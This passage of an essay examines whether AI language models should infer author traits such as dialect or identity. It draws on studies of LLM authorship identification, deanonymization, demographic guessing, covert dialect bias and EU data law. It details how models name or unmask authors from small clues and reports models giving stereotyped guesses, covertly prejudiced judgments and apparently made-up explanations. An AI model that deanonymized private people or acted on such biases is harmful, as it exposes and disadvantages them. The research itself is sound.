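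General conventions can also replace some reasoning about the speaker. Borg imagines someone who answers a dinner invitation with "Umm, oh look, there's a three-legged dog over there." The host could work out what the speaker must be thinking, or could apply a general rule that an irrelevant reply to an invitation is a refusal. The rule would lead to the same conclusion even if the speaker were a complete stranger. But the rule belongs to a community, so the host may need to know whether the stranger follows it.

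### Questions whose answers should not vary

Another argument is that a reader should answer some questions the same way whoever asks them. The product of two numbers doesn't depend on the asker's dialect, so a system that gives two askers different products for the same numbers has made at least one mistake. Similarly, paracetamol and acetaminophen are the British and American names for the same drug, so a question about its safe daily limit for a healthy adult should get the same answer whichever name the asker uses.

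In these cases, once a system knows what a person is asking, the person's dialect gives it no further reason to change the answer. But dialect can still matter earlier, when the system is working out what the question is. Wolfram and Schilling ask students to evaluate a claim from Eleanor Wilson Orr's 1987 book *Twice as Less*, which traced many working-class African American students' difficulties with mathematics to grammatical differences between their dialect and standard English. Whether or not Orr was right, a teacher who doesn't understand how a student compares two quantities has to find out what the student means before turning to the arithmetic, which is the same for everyone.

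Some answers should depend on a trait because the question is partly about that trait. Whether someone may vote depends on their age and citizenship, and the right dose of a child's medicine depends on the child's age or weight. Even then, the trait that matters may not be the author's. A parent who asks about a feverish toddler writes like an adult, and a system that inferred the patient's age from the prose could recommend a dangerous dose. Asking the patient's age would be safer than guessing it. A ten-year-old who asks why the sky is blue should get a simpler explanation than a physics student, but the two explanations should not contradict each other.

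### A dialect label in all but name

Critics can object that a system that recognises a dialect's features has effectively inferred the dialect. Demszky and colleagues' own work provides evidence for this. They used their feature detectors to rank texts by their density of Indian English features and to distinguish Indian from American English accurately.

Suppose three features are each four times as likely in Indian English as in American English, and occur independently of one another. A reader who starts with even odds and notices all three can multiply 4 × 4 × 4 to get odds of 64 to 1, a probability of more than 98%, that the text is Indian English. Once the reader has recognised the features, the calculation requires no further information.

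The reply is that being able to calculate something is different from having calculated it. A year's receipts determine how much their owner spent, but nobody knows the total until someone adds them up. Similarly, a reader might interpret each of the three constructions correctly without combining them into an estimate of the author's dialect. A reader who did make the estimate could still leave it out of every answer.

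This reply is convincing when the reader can interpret each construction separately. It is weaker when one expression is ambiguous and others help to clarify it, as "robot" and "braai" help to clarify "just now". A reader could in principle learn how every feature bears on every other, but 22 features make 231 pairs. A reader who keeps a running estimate of the dialect needs to learn only 22 links, one between each feature and the dialect, and can also interpret new combinations. Any system that learns to read many dialects would therefore benefit from forming something close to a dialect estimate, even if nobody designed it to. The estimate would not have to include the author's race, age, gender or occupation, although dialect is evidence of some of these.

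The strength of the objection depends on what the system must avoid. If it must prevent any probe from reading the dialect from its representations, the shoebox reply fails, because representations that preserve the features also preserve the evidence of the dialect. If it must only avoid calculating the trait or acting on it, the reply may succeed.

### Observations that would separate the two positions

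A simple experiment is to change a cue to the author's background without changing the literal content, such as replacing "color" with "colour", and see whether the reader interprets the rest of the text differently. Both positions predict no difference when the surrounding words settle the meaning, so the test is informative only for ambiguous text. If readers who ignore the spelling interpret that text as accurately as readers who use it, the separability position is right about those cases. Higher accuracy from using the spelling would show that cues to the author help, but the reader may have linked the spelling directly to the meaning without estimating where the author comes from.

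A more revealing test would disrupt a model's estimate of an author's dialect while leaving intact its ability to recognise individual constructions. If the model still understood dialect texts as well as before, it would not have needed the estimate. If its comprehension fell more than it did after an equally large disruption to something unrelated, the result would favour inseparability.

Another test uses writers whose language doesn't match their background, such as the American journalist in London or a white speaker who grew up using habitual "be". A reader who relied on the author's actual group would tend to misinterpret these writers, even with accurate information about them, while a reader who relied on the constructions would not. If the second reader also understood everyone else as well as the first did, knowing the author's group would have added nothing to comprehension.

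## The case for allowing broad traits but not individual identification

A reader who works out that a reviewer is British can interpret "quite good" as lukewarm without knowing the reviewer's name. This suggests a compromise in which readers could infer traits that many people share, such as dialect and occupation, but stop before identifying a particular person. On this view, identifying the person adds a great deal of risk while barely improving the reader's understanding of the text.

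Suppose a note on a building site reads: "The beam on the first floor has failed. Table it for Monday." In Britain the first floor is the one above the ground floor, but in the United States it is usually the ground floor itself. To table something is to put it up for discussion in Britain and to put it off in America. An engineer may also say that a beam has failed when it doesn't pass a strength check, even if it is still holding up the ceiling. "Probably a British engineer" helps with all three. If the reader then learns that the engineer is called Helen Marsh, the interpretation stays the same. The traits and the text together screen off the name:

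P(meaning | text, traits, name) = P(meaning | text, traits)

The equation fails for readers who know Marsh. If her colleagues have noticed that she calls every hairline crack a failure, they learn something from her name that they would not learn from "British engineer". But a name helps only readers who already know something about the person, and most readers of most texts do not know the author.

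### Naming an author from one text

The first reports of language models recognising authors were anecdotes. *Language Models Model Us* describes a demonstration in which an early version of GPT-4 named the prolific blogger Gwern, with 92% confidence, from a 300-word comment. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished column, from a school progress report, and from a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar result for the columnist Megan McArdle, using 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that a model identified Semafor journalist Tom Chivers from a passage in his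 2019 book, though the book could have been in the model's training data.

Other people's results were less consistent. Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, reported that Claude reliably named him although he was a very minor internet personality. According to an update on the copy posted to the forum LessWrong, *claude knows who you are*, the test had worked at least 90% of the time one day and about 15% the next. Some commenters there reproduced the result and others could not. One pointed out that people who succeed are more likely to report it, so nobody knew the true success rate.

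In November 2026, Desai and colleagues tested whether models could identify the author of a single text. They asked each model for the author's name, the evidence for it and a level of confidence. The models had no web access or other tools, no list of candidates and no other writing samples. An earlier study, *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), had found answers to such open-ended questions too messy to score, so it gave the models five possible authors instead.

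The largest test used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people wrote for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had been public, so no model could have memorised who wrote them. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer 55.4% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 48.8%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 37.7%, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 22.3% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.4%. These scores allow for abbreviated first names and differences in middle names, and requiring an exact match lowers Fable 5.2's score to 50.1%. Someone picking at random from the list of reviewers would be right about once in 3,300 tries, and the models didn't have the list.

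The other tests used smaller collections:

| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews by six people, including four of the researchers | 398 | 56% | 41% |
| New research papers on language processing (any co-author counts) | 120 | 46% | 35% |
| New short stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32% | 20% |
| New Reddit comments (exact username) | 1,258 | 31% | 17% |
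| New signed reviews from journals | 1,559 | 21% | 15% |

A detector classified about half of the journal reviews as AI-written. Without those reviews, Fable 5.2's score rises to 39%, and it reached 78% on reviews from the *Nature* family of journals.

The averages combine very different results for different groups of authors. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote all 34 stories by people with more than 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books, but only three of the 71 stories by people with no profile there. On Reddit, it identified who wrote 69% of comments by users who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over a year, but only 2% of comments by users who had not posted there in that time.

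Fable 5.2's confidence was also a good guide to which of its answers were right, although it was too low overall. On the public texts, its average confidence was 17% and its accuracy 27%. A quarter of its answers had a confidence of at least 25%, and 87% of those were correct. Someone who acted only on those answers would be wrong about one time in eight and would still identify about four-fifths of the authors that the model could name. Only 0.3% of its answers were wrong names given with a confidence of 80% or more. DeepSeek's confidence was almost useless by comparison, averaging 43% for answers that were right 5% of the time.

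Knowing who works on what explains some of this success. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 five keywords describing each of 34 recent papers and asked for two researchers who work on the problem. One of the two was an author of the paper 12% of the time. The figure rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and was 76% when the model was given the full text and asked who wrote it. For journal reviews, models named the reviewer 2% of the time from the title and abstract of the paper under review and 28% of the time from the review itself, so most of their evidence about reviewers came from what the reviewers had written.

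### What the models know about the people they name

A name is an arbitrary label, so a reader cannot work out from an unsigned text alone that its author is called Helen Marsh. To name the author, the reader needs both a description of the author drawn from the text and knowledge of named people to compare it with. Only the description could help someone who doesn't know the author understand the text.

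The results fit this account well. In separate queries, Desai and colleagues gave the models only a name or username and asked them to rate their familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 92% of the stories by people it rated as highly familiar, and none of the 91 stories by people it rated as unfamiliar. On the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 named 76% of the reviewers it gave the top rating and none of those it rated 0.

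Gemini 4 Argon's ratings of the story writers predicted Opus 5.5's successes as well as Opus 5.5's own ratings did, so the ratings are unlikely to be a quirk of one model. Both models' ratings probably reflect how much of a person's writing is available to train on. Well-known writers might also be easier to recognise because their styles are more distinctive, but a reader still has to have seen a style before to attach a name to it.

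The stored knowledge also lets a model go from a username to a writing style. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts, asked it to write two comments in the style of each, and then asked it who had written them. It recognised the target in at least one of its own imitations for 45% of the accounts that it had rated as familiar and recognised from real comments, but for none of the accounts that were neither familiar nor recognised.

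Recognising an individual author does not seem necessary for understanding a text. Fable 5.2 identified Joyce Carol Oates from a new story with 93% confidence, but a story by an unknown writer need not be any harder to follow. The hairdresser who could no longer recognise her children's voices, but could still judge a speaker's gender, shows a similar separation in people between identifying individuals and judging broad traits.

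### Authors the models hardly know

Some results fit less neatly. With more time to reason, Fable 5.2 named far more of the Reddit users it rated as only a little familiar, rising from about 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to around 40% at the highest (the paper gives both 38% and 44%). There were only 19 such accounts, but Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also improved most on slightly familiar users. Fable 5.2 did not improve on highly familiar users, since it already named about nine in ten of them. Among users with the lowest familiarity ratings, it named about 8% at the highest setting and none at any other.

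Desai and colleagues compare this to factual question answering, where extra reasoning helps models recall rare facts more than popular ones. That explanation still links the result to stored knowledge, but it implies that the model has stored more than the ratings suggest. Alternatively, the model may have used the extra time to narrow down the author by deduction. The experiment doesn't rule this out, and both could be happening at once.

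A model can also name people it rates as not very familiar, although even a rating of 1 does not mean total unfamiliarity. Opus 5.5 named 6 of the 16 reviewers for *Nature*-family journals whom it rated below 1.5, though a specialised review may have only a handful of possible authors. On Reddit, 70 of Gemini 4 Argon's 126 correct answers were for accounts it rated below 1.5, but it was right about only 6% of such accounts.

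The number of people at risk is also growing. Fable 5.2 named nearly twice as many Reddit users as Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier. A compromise that relied on models being unable to identify most people would not last. The argument that understanding a text doesn't require naming its author still holds, because being able to identify more people doesn't make identifying them more necessary.

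### How many traits make a name

A more basic objection is that there is no clear line between inferring broad traits and identifying a person. There are about eight billion people, and halving that number 33 times leaves one. Learning a trait shared by a fraction p of the remaining people is equivalent to log₂(1/p) halvings, so enough ordinary traits will single out anybody.

Round numbers can illustrate the earlier example of the engineer. About 68 million people live in Britain. If one in 500 is an engineer of the right kind, 136,000 people fit the description. If one in 700 of those lives in a particular town, about 190 are left. An age band that covers a tenth of them leaves 19, and if one in six of those is a woman, about three remain. A passing mention of beekeeping could then identify Helen Marsh, even though she shares every fact on the list with many other people.

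The idea predates language models. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, date of birth and gender together could single out 87% of the US population. A text's subject and format can also greatly reduce the number of possible authors. A reader who recognises a text as an ICML 2020 review has only 3,342 candidates left, and halving that number fewer than 12 times would leave one person.

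One of Fable 5.2's explanations seems to describe the same process. It correctly named a reviewer for *Nature Sustainability*, with 27% confidence, and cited three clues: the reviewer's self-description as a wellbeing researcher, a specialist's view of whether economic growth makes people happier, and British spelling with slightly non-native syntax. But the explanation may not describe how the model reached the name. Piper found that Claude's reasons for naming her were often nonsense, and suspected that it made them up afterwards. Desai and colleagues found outside support for about 96% of the factual claims they checked in explanations of the ICML guesses, but this doesn't show that the model based its guesses on those claims.

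Lermen and colleagues provide much better evidence that ordinary details can identify someone when combined. They used language models to compare what people had written or revealed in different places, and let the models decline to answer. They mainly measured precision, the share of proposed matches that were right, and recall, the share of people with a true match whom the system correctly found.

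In one test, researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from descriptions of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, and gave the descriptions to an agent with web access. The agent identified 67% of the users at 90% precision. In another test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. Their system correctly matched 45.1% of the profiles at 99% precision, whereas an older method that compared lists of attributes matched 0.1%.

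Another test shows directly how clues that reveal little on their own can add up to identify someone. Lermen and colleagues divided Reddit users' comments about films between two sets of forums, then tried to match each user's two halves using only the films and what the users had said about them. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for people who had mentioned a single film in both halves and 48.1% for people who had mentioned ten or more.

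These recall figures are probably too high for people who are trying to stay anonymous. The Hacker News users had all linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so they may have been less careful than most. The film test avoided that bias, but two halves of one account are likely to resemble each other more than two separate accounts do. Lermen and colleagues also tested genuinely anonymised interviews that Anthropic had conducted with scientists about their use of AI. Of 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the agent appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly, though the researchers could not be certain of the matches.

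No list of permitted traits guarantees anonymity, as the composition argument shows, but using a few traits doesn't have to lead to a name. "British engineer" uses about 16 of the 33 halvings needed to single out one person and leaves 136,000 people. Identification also depends on the guesses being right. If each of the five guesses about Marsh has an 85% chance of being correct, and the errors are independent, there is only a 44% chance that all five are correct. Even if they are, someone still has to match "the beekeeping engineer" to a person, from memory or by searching, and a system could leave out that step without changing how it reads the note.

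A rule could therefore limit the combination of traits instead of each trait individually. Databases can follow a rule like this, called k-anonymity, which requires each person's identifying details to match those of at least k − 1 others. A similar rule for a language model might let it estimate an author's traits only while at least, say, 10,000 people match all its estimates. Lermen and colleagues warn that k-anonymity was designed for structured records and doesn't account for attacks on free text. Limiting one model's estimates also wouldn't change the text, so anyone with another model could use it to narrow down the author further.

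Such a limit could occasionally hinder understanding, because some useful traits are narrow. A few hundred people may speak a village dialect, and a dozen may share a laboratory's slang. Piper tried Claude on messages by a close friend with little public writing. It failed to name the friend but guessed two other members of the same private chat channel. It had apparently recognised the habits of a small circle and picked its better-known members. A reader would need to recognise that circle, a much smaller group than British engineers, to understand its jokes, but would not need to know which member was writing.

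### What a ban on names would cost

Sometimes identifying the author is the goal. Scholars try to settle who wrote disputed plays, and editors want to know whether a newly discovered letter is genuine. A model that never named authors could not do this work, but it could still understand the texts. The loss might be small for famous disputes because, as commenters on *claude knows who you are* observed, a model has already read what scholars think about Shakespeare, so its verdict could simply repeat theirs. A separate tool that compared a disputed text with samples from a few candidates would partly avoid this problem without having to name strangers.

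Parody is a more awkward case, because someone who doesn't recognise Hemingway's style in a mock-heroic account of buying a sandwich will miss much of what its author meant. A ban on naming authors would not strictly apply, since Hemingway didn't write the parody. But a system that could no longer connect styles with people would miss the joke, as would one that could no longer recognise unattributed quotations. Developers would have to stop the system from naming authors, or just private individuals, while preserving the rest of its ability to connect text with people.

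The ability to interpret messages from a known correspondent is easier to protect. An assistant that handles somebody's email needs to know that "the usual place" means one café when Sam writes and another when Priya does. The message header already gives the sender's name, so the assistant doesn't have to infer it. A ban on identification could let a system use names it has been given but forbid it from guessing others.

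When someone messages the user from an unknown number and claims to be their daughter, calling the daughter's old number would be a better check than guessing from the writing style who sent it. Style is weak proof of identity, especially now that models can imitate the people they recognise.

Models already decline to name people under some conditions, which shows that naming can be reduced without retraining. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2, in one line, who had written each of 500 Reddit comments. It named someone for 296 comments through Anthropic's programming interface, but for only 34 through Claude Code, the company's coding tool. The model and the comments were the same, so the difference came from how readily it answered rather than from what it had learned.

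Neither Desai and colleagues nor Lermen and colleagues tested whether a model understands texts less well when it cannot identify their authors, and the informal reports didn't either. The case for the compromise therefore rests on the screening-off argument and on the fact that people routinely understand strangers. A direct test would be to ask a model questions about the content of stories by familiar and unfamiliar writers, then repeat the questions after disrupting the model's links between styles and names. If the compromise is right, scores should hardly change for the unfamiliar writers, and any drop for the familiar ones should be limited to passages that depend on knowing the writer.

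## The case for restricting disclosure and use instead of inference

In Claude Code, Fable 5.2 named fewer authors even though it had just as much information about them. Supporters of the fourth position would handle every author trait this way, letting a reader infer whatever it can but limiting whom it tells and how it uses the result.

Employment law in many countries already restricts use rather than inference. An interviewer can hardly avoid noticing a candidate's sex, approximate age and accent. The law allows this, but forbids interviewers to reject somebody for being a woman or for being Black. A similar rule for language models wouldn't reduce their comprehension, because they would process text exactly as before. It would also apply to behaviour that outsiders can observe, such as what a chatbot tells people. Checking what the chatbot has inferred requires a probe and access to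 its representations.

### Who may learn what

A rule on disclosure needs a way to tell harmful disclosures from harmless ones. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers one in *Privacy in Context* (2010). Her theory, contextual integrity, holds that people expect their information to move in ways that fit the setting in which they shared it, not to stay secret. Five parameters describe each movement: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes (the "transmission principle"). Changing any one of them can turn an acceptable disclosure into a violation.

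Suppose a customer writes to a pharmacy's chatbot: "Had this cough a fortnight. Forty year down the pit and never missed a shift." The pit is probably a coal mine, and "forty year" without the final "s" is common in northern English dialects. The chatbot infers that the customer is a retired miner from the north of England. It could pass this on in two ways:

| Parameter | First disclosure | Second disclosure |
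|---|---|---|
| Subject | The customer | The customer |
| Sender | The chatbot | The chatbot |
| Recipient | The pharmacist | A life insurer |
| Type of information | Probable former occupation | Probable former occupation |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, to help treat the cough | For a fee, without the customer's knowledge |

Most people would want the pharmacist to know, since coal dust damages lungs, but would object to the insurer knowing. A ban on inferring occupation would prevent both disclosures. It would also leave the chatbot unable to make much sense of the second sentence.

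The theory relies on settled expectations. People have had centuries to form them about pharmacies but only a few years to form them about chatbots, so they may disagree about what a general-purpose assistant may pass on, and to whom. The theory also fits disclosure better than use. If the pharmacy quietly charged retired miners more for cough syrup, it would share no information with anyone new, but the customer would still have reason to object.

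In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford argued that European data protection law gives people more control over the data they hand over than over the conclusions companies draw from it. They proposed a right that would apply to high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, or that are hard to verify but are used in important decisions. Before relying on such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and how reliable the method is. The person concerned could then challenge the inference.

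An insurer that wanted to price life insurance from messages sent to a pharmacy's chatbot would probably fail at the first step, because customers don't write to a pharmacy to be assessed for insurance. If it got past that step, a customer recorded as a miner after mentioning 40 years in "the pit" could have the record corrected if they had actually played the oboe in an orchestra pit. The right would not stop the chatbot from taking "the pit" to mean a mine while working out what the customer was asking, unless that guess then fed into a decision that mattered.

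### European law in late 2026

The proposal is not law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers inferred traits of an identifiable person like other personal data, with stricter rules for special categories. These include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, but not age, gender, region or occupation.

In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice decided in case C-184/20 that data can belong to a special category because of what someone could infer from them. A Lithuanian law required certain people who received public funds to file declarations of interests. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains that the authorities published these declarations online, including information about the person's spouse or partner. A man who names his husband on such a form reveals his sexual orientation without stating it. The court held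 that publishing this information counted as processing special-category data, and Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* says the holding covers any personal data liable to reveal sensitive information indirectly. In 2024 the court treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even though a customer might be buying for someone else.

This ruling is an awkward precedent for anyone who wants to regulate only disclosure and use. A message written in African American English is evidence of its author's ethnic origin even if no one infers it. Read literally, the ruling might apply the stricter rules to storing the message, even if the company never thought about the author's ethnicity.

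The European Commission considered changing this part of the law in 2025, when it drafted the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital rules. Newman (2025) reported in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* that the final proposal left the change out. The proposal did include an exception for developing and operating AI. According to the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, the exception would apply only where a company processes sensitive data without aiming to. In an April 2026 note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, the Council proposed limiting the exception to "incidental and residual" processing.

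That distinction is close to the one this position needs. The exception would probably cover a chatbot that registers a dialect while answering a question about rent, but not a product that sorts customers by ethnicity. But the exception isn't in force. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026 and added safeguards to the exception, as the Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* describes. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, noted on October 22 that the European Parliament still had to settle its own position before it could negotiate with the Council.

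For ordinary traits such as region, a company needs one of the GDPR's general legal grounds, and many rely on a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the effect on the person. The Commission wanted the GDPR to state that developing and operating AI can be such an interest. Governments moved that clause out of the binding text in May 2026 and back into it in September, according to European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut*. Data protection authorities already accept legitimate interest as a ground for AI in principle, but they judge each case separately.

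The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans systems that categorise individuals from their biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban probably doesn't cover ordinary text. The Act defines biometric data as the product of technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as facial images or fingerprints. The Commission's 2025 guidelines, in discussing the Act's separate ban on some emotion recognition, treat the way a person types as biometric but not the content of what they write, though a lawyer could argue that writing style is a behavioural characteristic. A voice recording can provide biometric data, so the Act could ban a system built to infer race from recorded speech but allow one that does the same from a transcript.

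### Guesses from questions that reveal almost nothing

If limits belong on disclosure, it matters how readily models state traits. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on 212 questions chosen to contain no explicit sign of who was asking, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?" For each question, the model had to guess the asker's gender, race, income, location and education from two options each.

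GPT-4.1 Mini, Grok-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku guessed the asker's traits almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Qwen2.5-72B guessed education for more than 95% of questions but rarely guessed race or gender. Larger models were not consistently more cautious than smaller ones. When models did guess, they mostly chose White, high-income, urban and highly educated, and most of them chose male more often than female. They tended to guess female for topics such as caring, teaching and planning trips. One model guessed that a woman had asked a question about a cruise, and gave an assumed preference for planning ahead as one reason.

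The prompt required the models to look for clues about the asker and decide on the best options, which did not include "unknown". A model that answered "male" was following instructions. The high rates therefore show how easily a request can extract a baseless guess, but they don't measure how often chatbots make such remarks unprompted.

Panda and colleagues then added an instruction not to rely on stereotypes and to answer "Unknown" where there were no clear clues. Guesses about gender and race almost disappeared. Most of the remaining guesses were about education, and Claude 3.5 Haiku still made more of them than the other models. The fix required no retraining, which supports the view that disclosure is fairly easy to limit. Because the new prompt made both changes at once, the experiment can't show which one reduced the guessing.

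### Answering as if the identity were absent

Limits on use are harder to apply, since a trait can affect an answer that never mentions it. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for 18 identities, including "high school", "Muslim", "unemployed", "senior citizen" and "nonbinary". They told a model that the user had one of these identities, then asked it questions whose answers should be the same for everyone.

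Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, differed by up to 3.8 percentage points between identities. A probe that used the model's internal state to distinguish true answers from false ones was 86–87% accurate whatever the identity. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the model encoded the same facts each time, and that the identity affected which answer it gave.

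Their remedy has three stages. First, a program finds words that state an identity, and a language model judges whether removing them would change the information needed for the answer. Second, a model rewrites the question without the irrelevant identities and answers that version. An optional third stage adapts the wording to the user, for example by making it easier for a high school student to read, and a further check discards the adapted version if its meaning has changed.

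The researchers tested the first two stages on three models and measured how far scores for individual identities were from the average for all 18. They also compared Llama's scores with its scores on the same questions without any mention of an identity.

| Test | Reduction in differences between identities | Llama's score, no identity mentioned | Llama's score, identity mentioned and then removed |
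|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 77% | 80.3 | 80.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89% | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 73% | 25.7 | 26.0 |
| StrongReject (refusing harmful requests) | 57% | 99.0 | 99.1 |

Answer quality therefore hardly changed. The differences between identities were mostly small to begin with, averaging between 0.35 and 1.5 points. The exception was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, where they averaged about 4.5 points on MMLU-Pro. That model accounts for much of the 89% reduction on that test, which is about 59% without it.

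Telling the models to ignore the user's identity worked much less reliably. It reduced the differences by only 11% on TruthfulQA but increased them by 32% on StrongReject. So an instruction that stops a model from stating a trait may do little to stop the trait from affecting its answers.

The method also depends on recognising identities, because the system has to detect a phrase like "I am a full-time worker" before it can assess whether it matters. People checked 500 of the rewritten questions and agreed with 98.8% of them. In one error, the system removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair, which changed the question.

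All 18 identities were stated outright, and Zhang and colleagues leave traits that show only in writing style to future work. This is a large gap because a dialect can affect every clause. Deleting "I am Asian" leaves the rest of a question unchanged, but removing a dialect means rewriting the input, which could change its meaning.

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

Companies sometimes want to infer a user's traits. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) says ChatGPT should respond differently to a 15-year-old than to an adult, and in January 2026 the company began estimating which users are under 18. According to *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system considers how long an account has existed, when its owner is usually active, how usage changes over time, and the age the user gave. The help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a user talks about.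 None of the three pages mentions spelling or style.

If the system places an account under 18, the account stays active but has no advertisements and restricts material such as graphic violence, sexual role play and advice that promotes extreme dieting. Users can see their age category in the settings, and adults wrongly placed under 18 can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document through an outside company, Persona. OpenAI then stops running age prediction on the account.

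OpenAI states the purpose of the inference, tells users the result and provides a way to contest it, as Wachter and Mittelstadt asked. Some information may still reach other people. The 2025 plan allowed for contacting the police, in rare cases, about an under-18 user in acute distress, and parents who link their accounts can receive alerts about signs of distress.

OpenAI chose to treat uncertain cases as under 18, so mistakes fall mainly on adults. It concedes that age will sometimes be hard to predict, even with the most advanced systems, but gives no error rate. Suppose that one account in ten belongs to a minor, and that the system catches 90% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults. Out of 1,000 accounts, it would flag 90 minors and 45 adults, so a third of those flagged would be adults. Those adults could then accept the restrictions or give Persona much better evidence of their age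 than the system had, by sending a picture of their face or a document with their exact date of birth.

### Silence about a trait

The main objection to this approach is that a trait can affect a model's answers even if the model never mentions it. OpenAI at least tells users about the age category, but a chatbot that refused to guess anybody's race might still give less helpful answers to people who write in African American English. Those people would see only their own answers, so they would have trouble noticing the difference.

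The best-known evidence comes from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, which Valentin Hofmann and three colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They adapted the matched-guise experiments that linguists use on human listeners, giving language models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 texts in African American English and in standard American English. Some of the texts were pairs with the same meaning. The researchers asked what the writers were like, without mentioning race, and the models associated the African American English texts with adjectives such as "lazy" and "dirty". When asked about Black people directly, GPT-4 responded with mostly favourable adjectives.

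Dialect also affected the models' decisions. They matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In hypothetical murder cases, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for defendants who used African American English and 22.8% for those who used standard English. Training with human feedback had improved models' overt statements about Black people but had not removed the prejudice against the dialect.

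These models are now several generations old, and later results are mixed. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) found that newer models still attached negative adjectives to dialect speakers. Telling the models that someone spoke a dialect produced more bias than showing them text written in it, so open prejudice had not disappeared either. OpenAI's 2024 study of fairness towards ChatGPT users varied the user's name instead of the dialect. It found harmful stereotypes in roughly 0.1% of responses overall, and in up to 1% for older models on some tasks.

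Panda and colleagues also looked for hidden use of the guessed gender. They compared a model's ordinary answer to each question with the answers it gave when told that the asker was a man or a woman, and reported that the ordinary answer was closer to the one for the gender it had guessed. For the 157 questions where GPT-4.1 had guessed "male", the average distance was 0.93 from the answers for a man and 0.96 from the answers for a woman. This is weak evidence that the guess affected the answer, since the topic could explain both. A question about caring for a relative might lead a model to guess "female" and also to give the kind of advice it would give a woman. In addition, 0.93 would be surprisingly high as a distance between two answers to the same question, but normal as a similarity. If the figures are similarities, the ordinary answers were closer to the ones for a woman.

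Hidden use is a serious problem for a rule that covers only disclosure, but it is less clearly a reason to ban inference. A model can mark an author down without first inferring that they are Black, because it may have learned to associate habitual "be" directly with unfavourable words. Removing the estimate of race would leave that association in place.

Restricting inference could even increase bias. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Blind* that training meant to make models behave better had increased their bias on word-association tests. The trained models were less likely to represent race internally when the context was ambiguous, which probably kept their safeguards from taking effect. Strengthening that internal representation reduced the bias.

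### Testing with matched pairs

Supporters of limits on use reply that hidden use leaves evidence in the system's answers. A tester can send the system pairs of messages with the same content in different dialects and compare the answers. Economists have long tested employers this way, by sending out CVs that differ only in the applicant's name.

One pair might be "My landlord be turning the heat off at night. Can he do that?" and "My landlord regularly turns the heat off at night. Can he do that?" The law is the same for both tenants, so a system that tells one about a complaints office and the other to talk to the landlord has treated them differently. With a numerical outcome, such as 1 for recommending a complaint and 0 for not, the average difference over n pairs is

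D = (1/n) Σ [f(xᵢ) − f(x′ᵢ)]

where xᵢ and x′ᵢ are the two versions of message i, and f gives the outcome for each. If dialect has no overall effect, D should be close to zero.

An average can hide differences that cancel out. A system that wrongly refuses dialect writers ten loans in one city and wrongly grants them ten in another has a D of zero. Testers should therefore also count how often the two versions of a message get different outcomes, and compare this with how often the same message sent twice gets different outcomes.

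Detecting a small effect requires many messages. A tester who treated the two sets of texts as independent samples would need about 830 texts in each dialect to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one Hofmann found in conviction rates. Detecting a gap of one percentage point around the same rates would take about 36,000 in each. Pairing the texts can reduce these numbers considerably, but a single tenant who gets a disappointing answer still can't tell whether dialect affected it. Regulators, researchers or the developers have to run the tests, and they learn only about the kinds of request they try.

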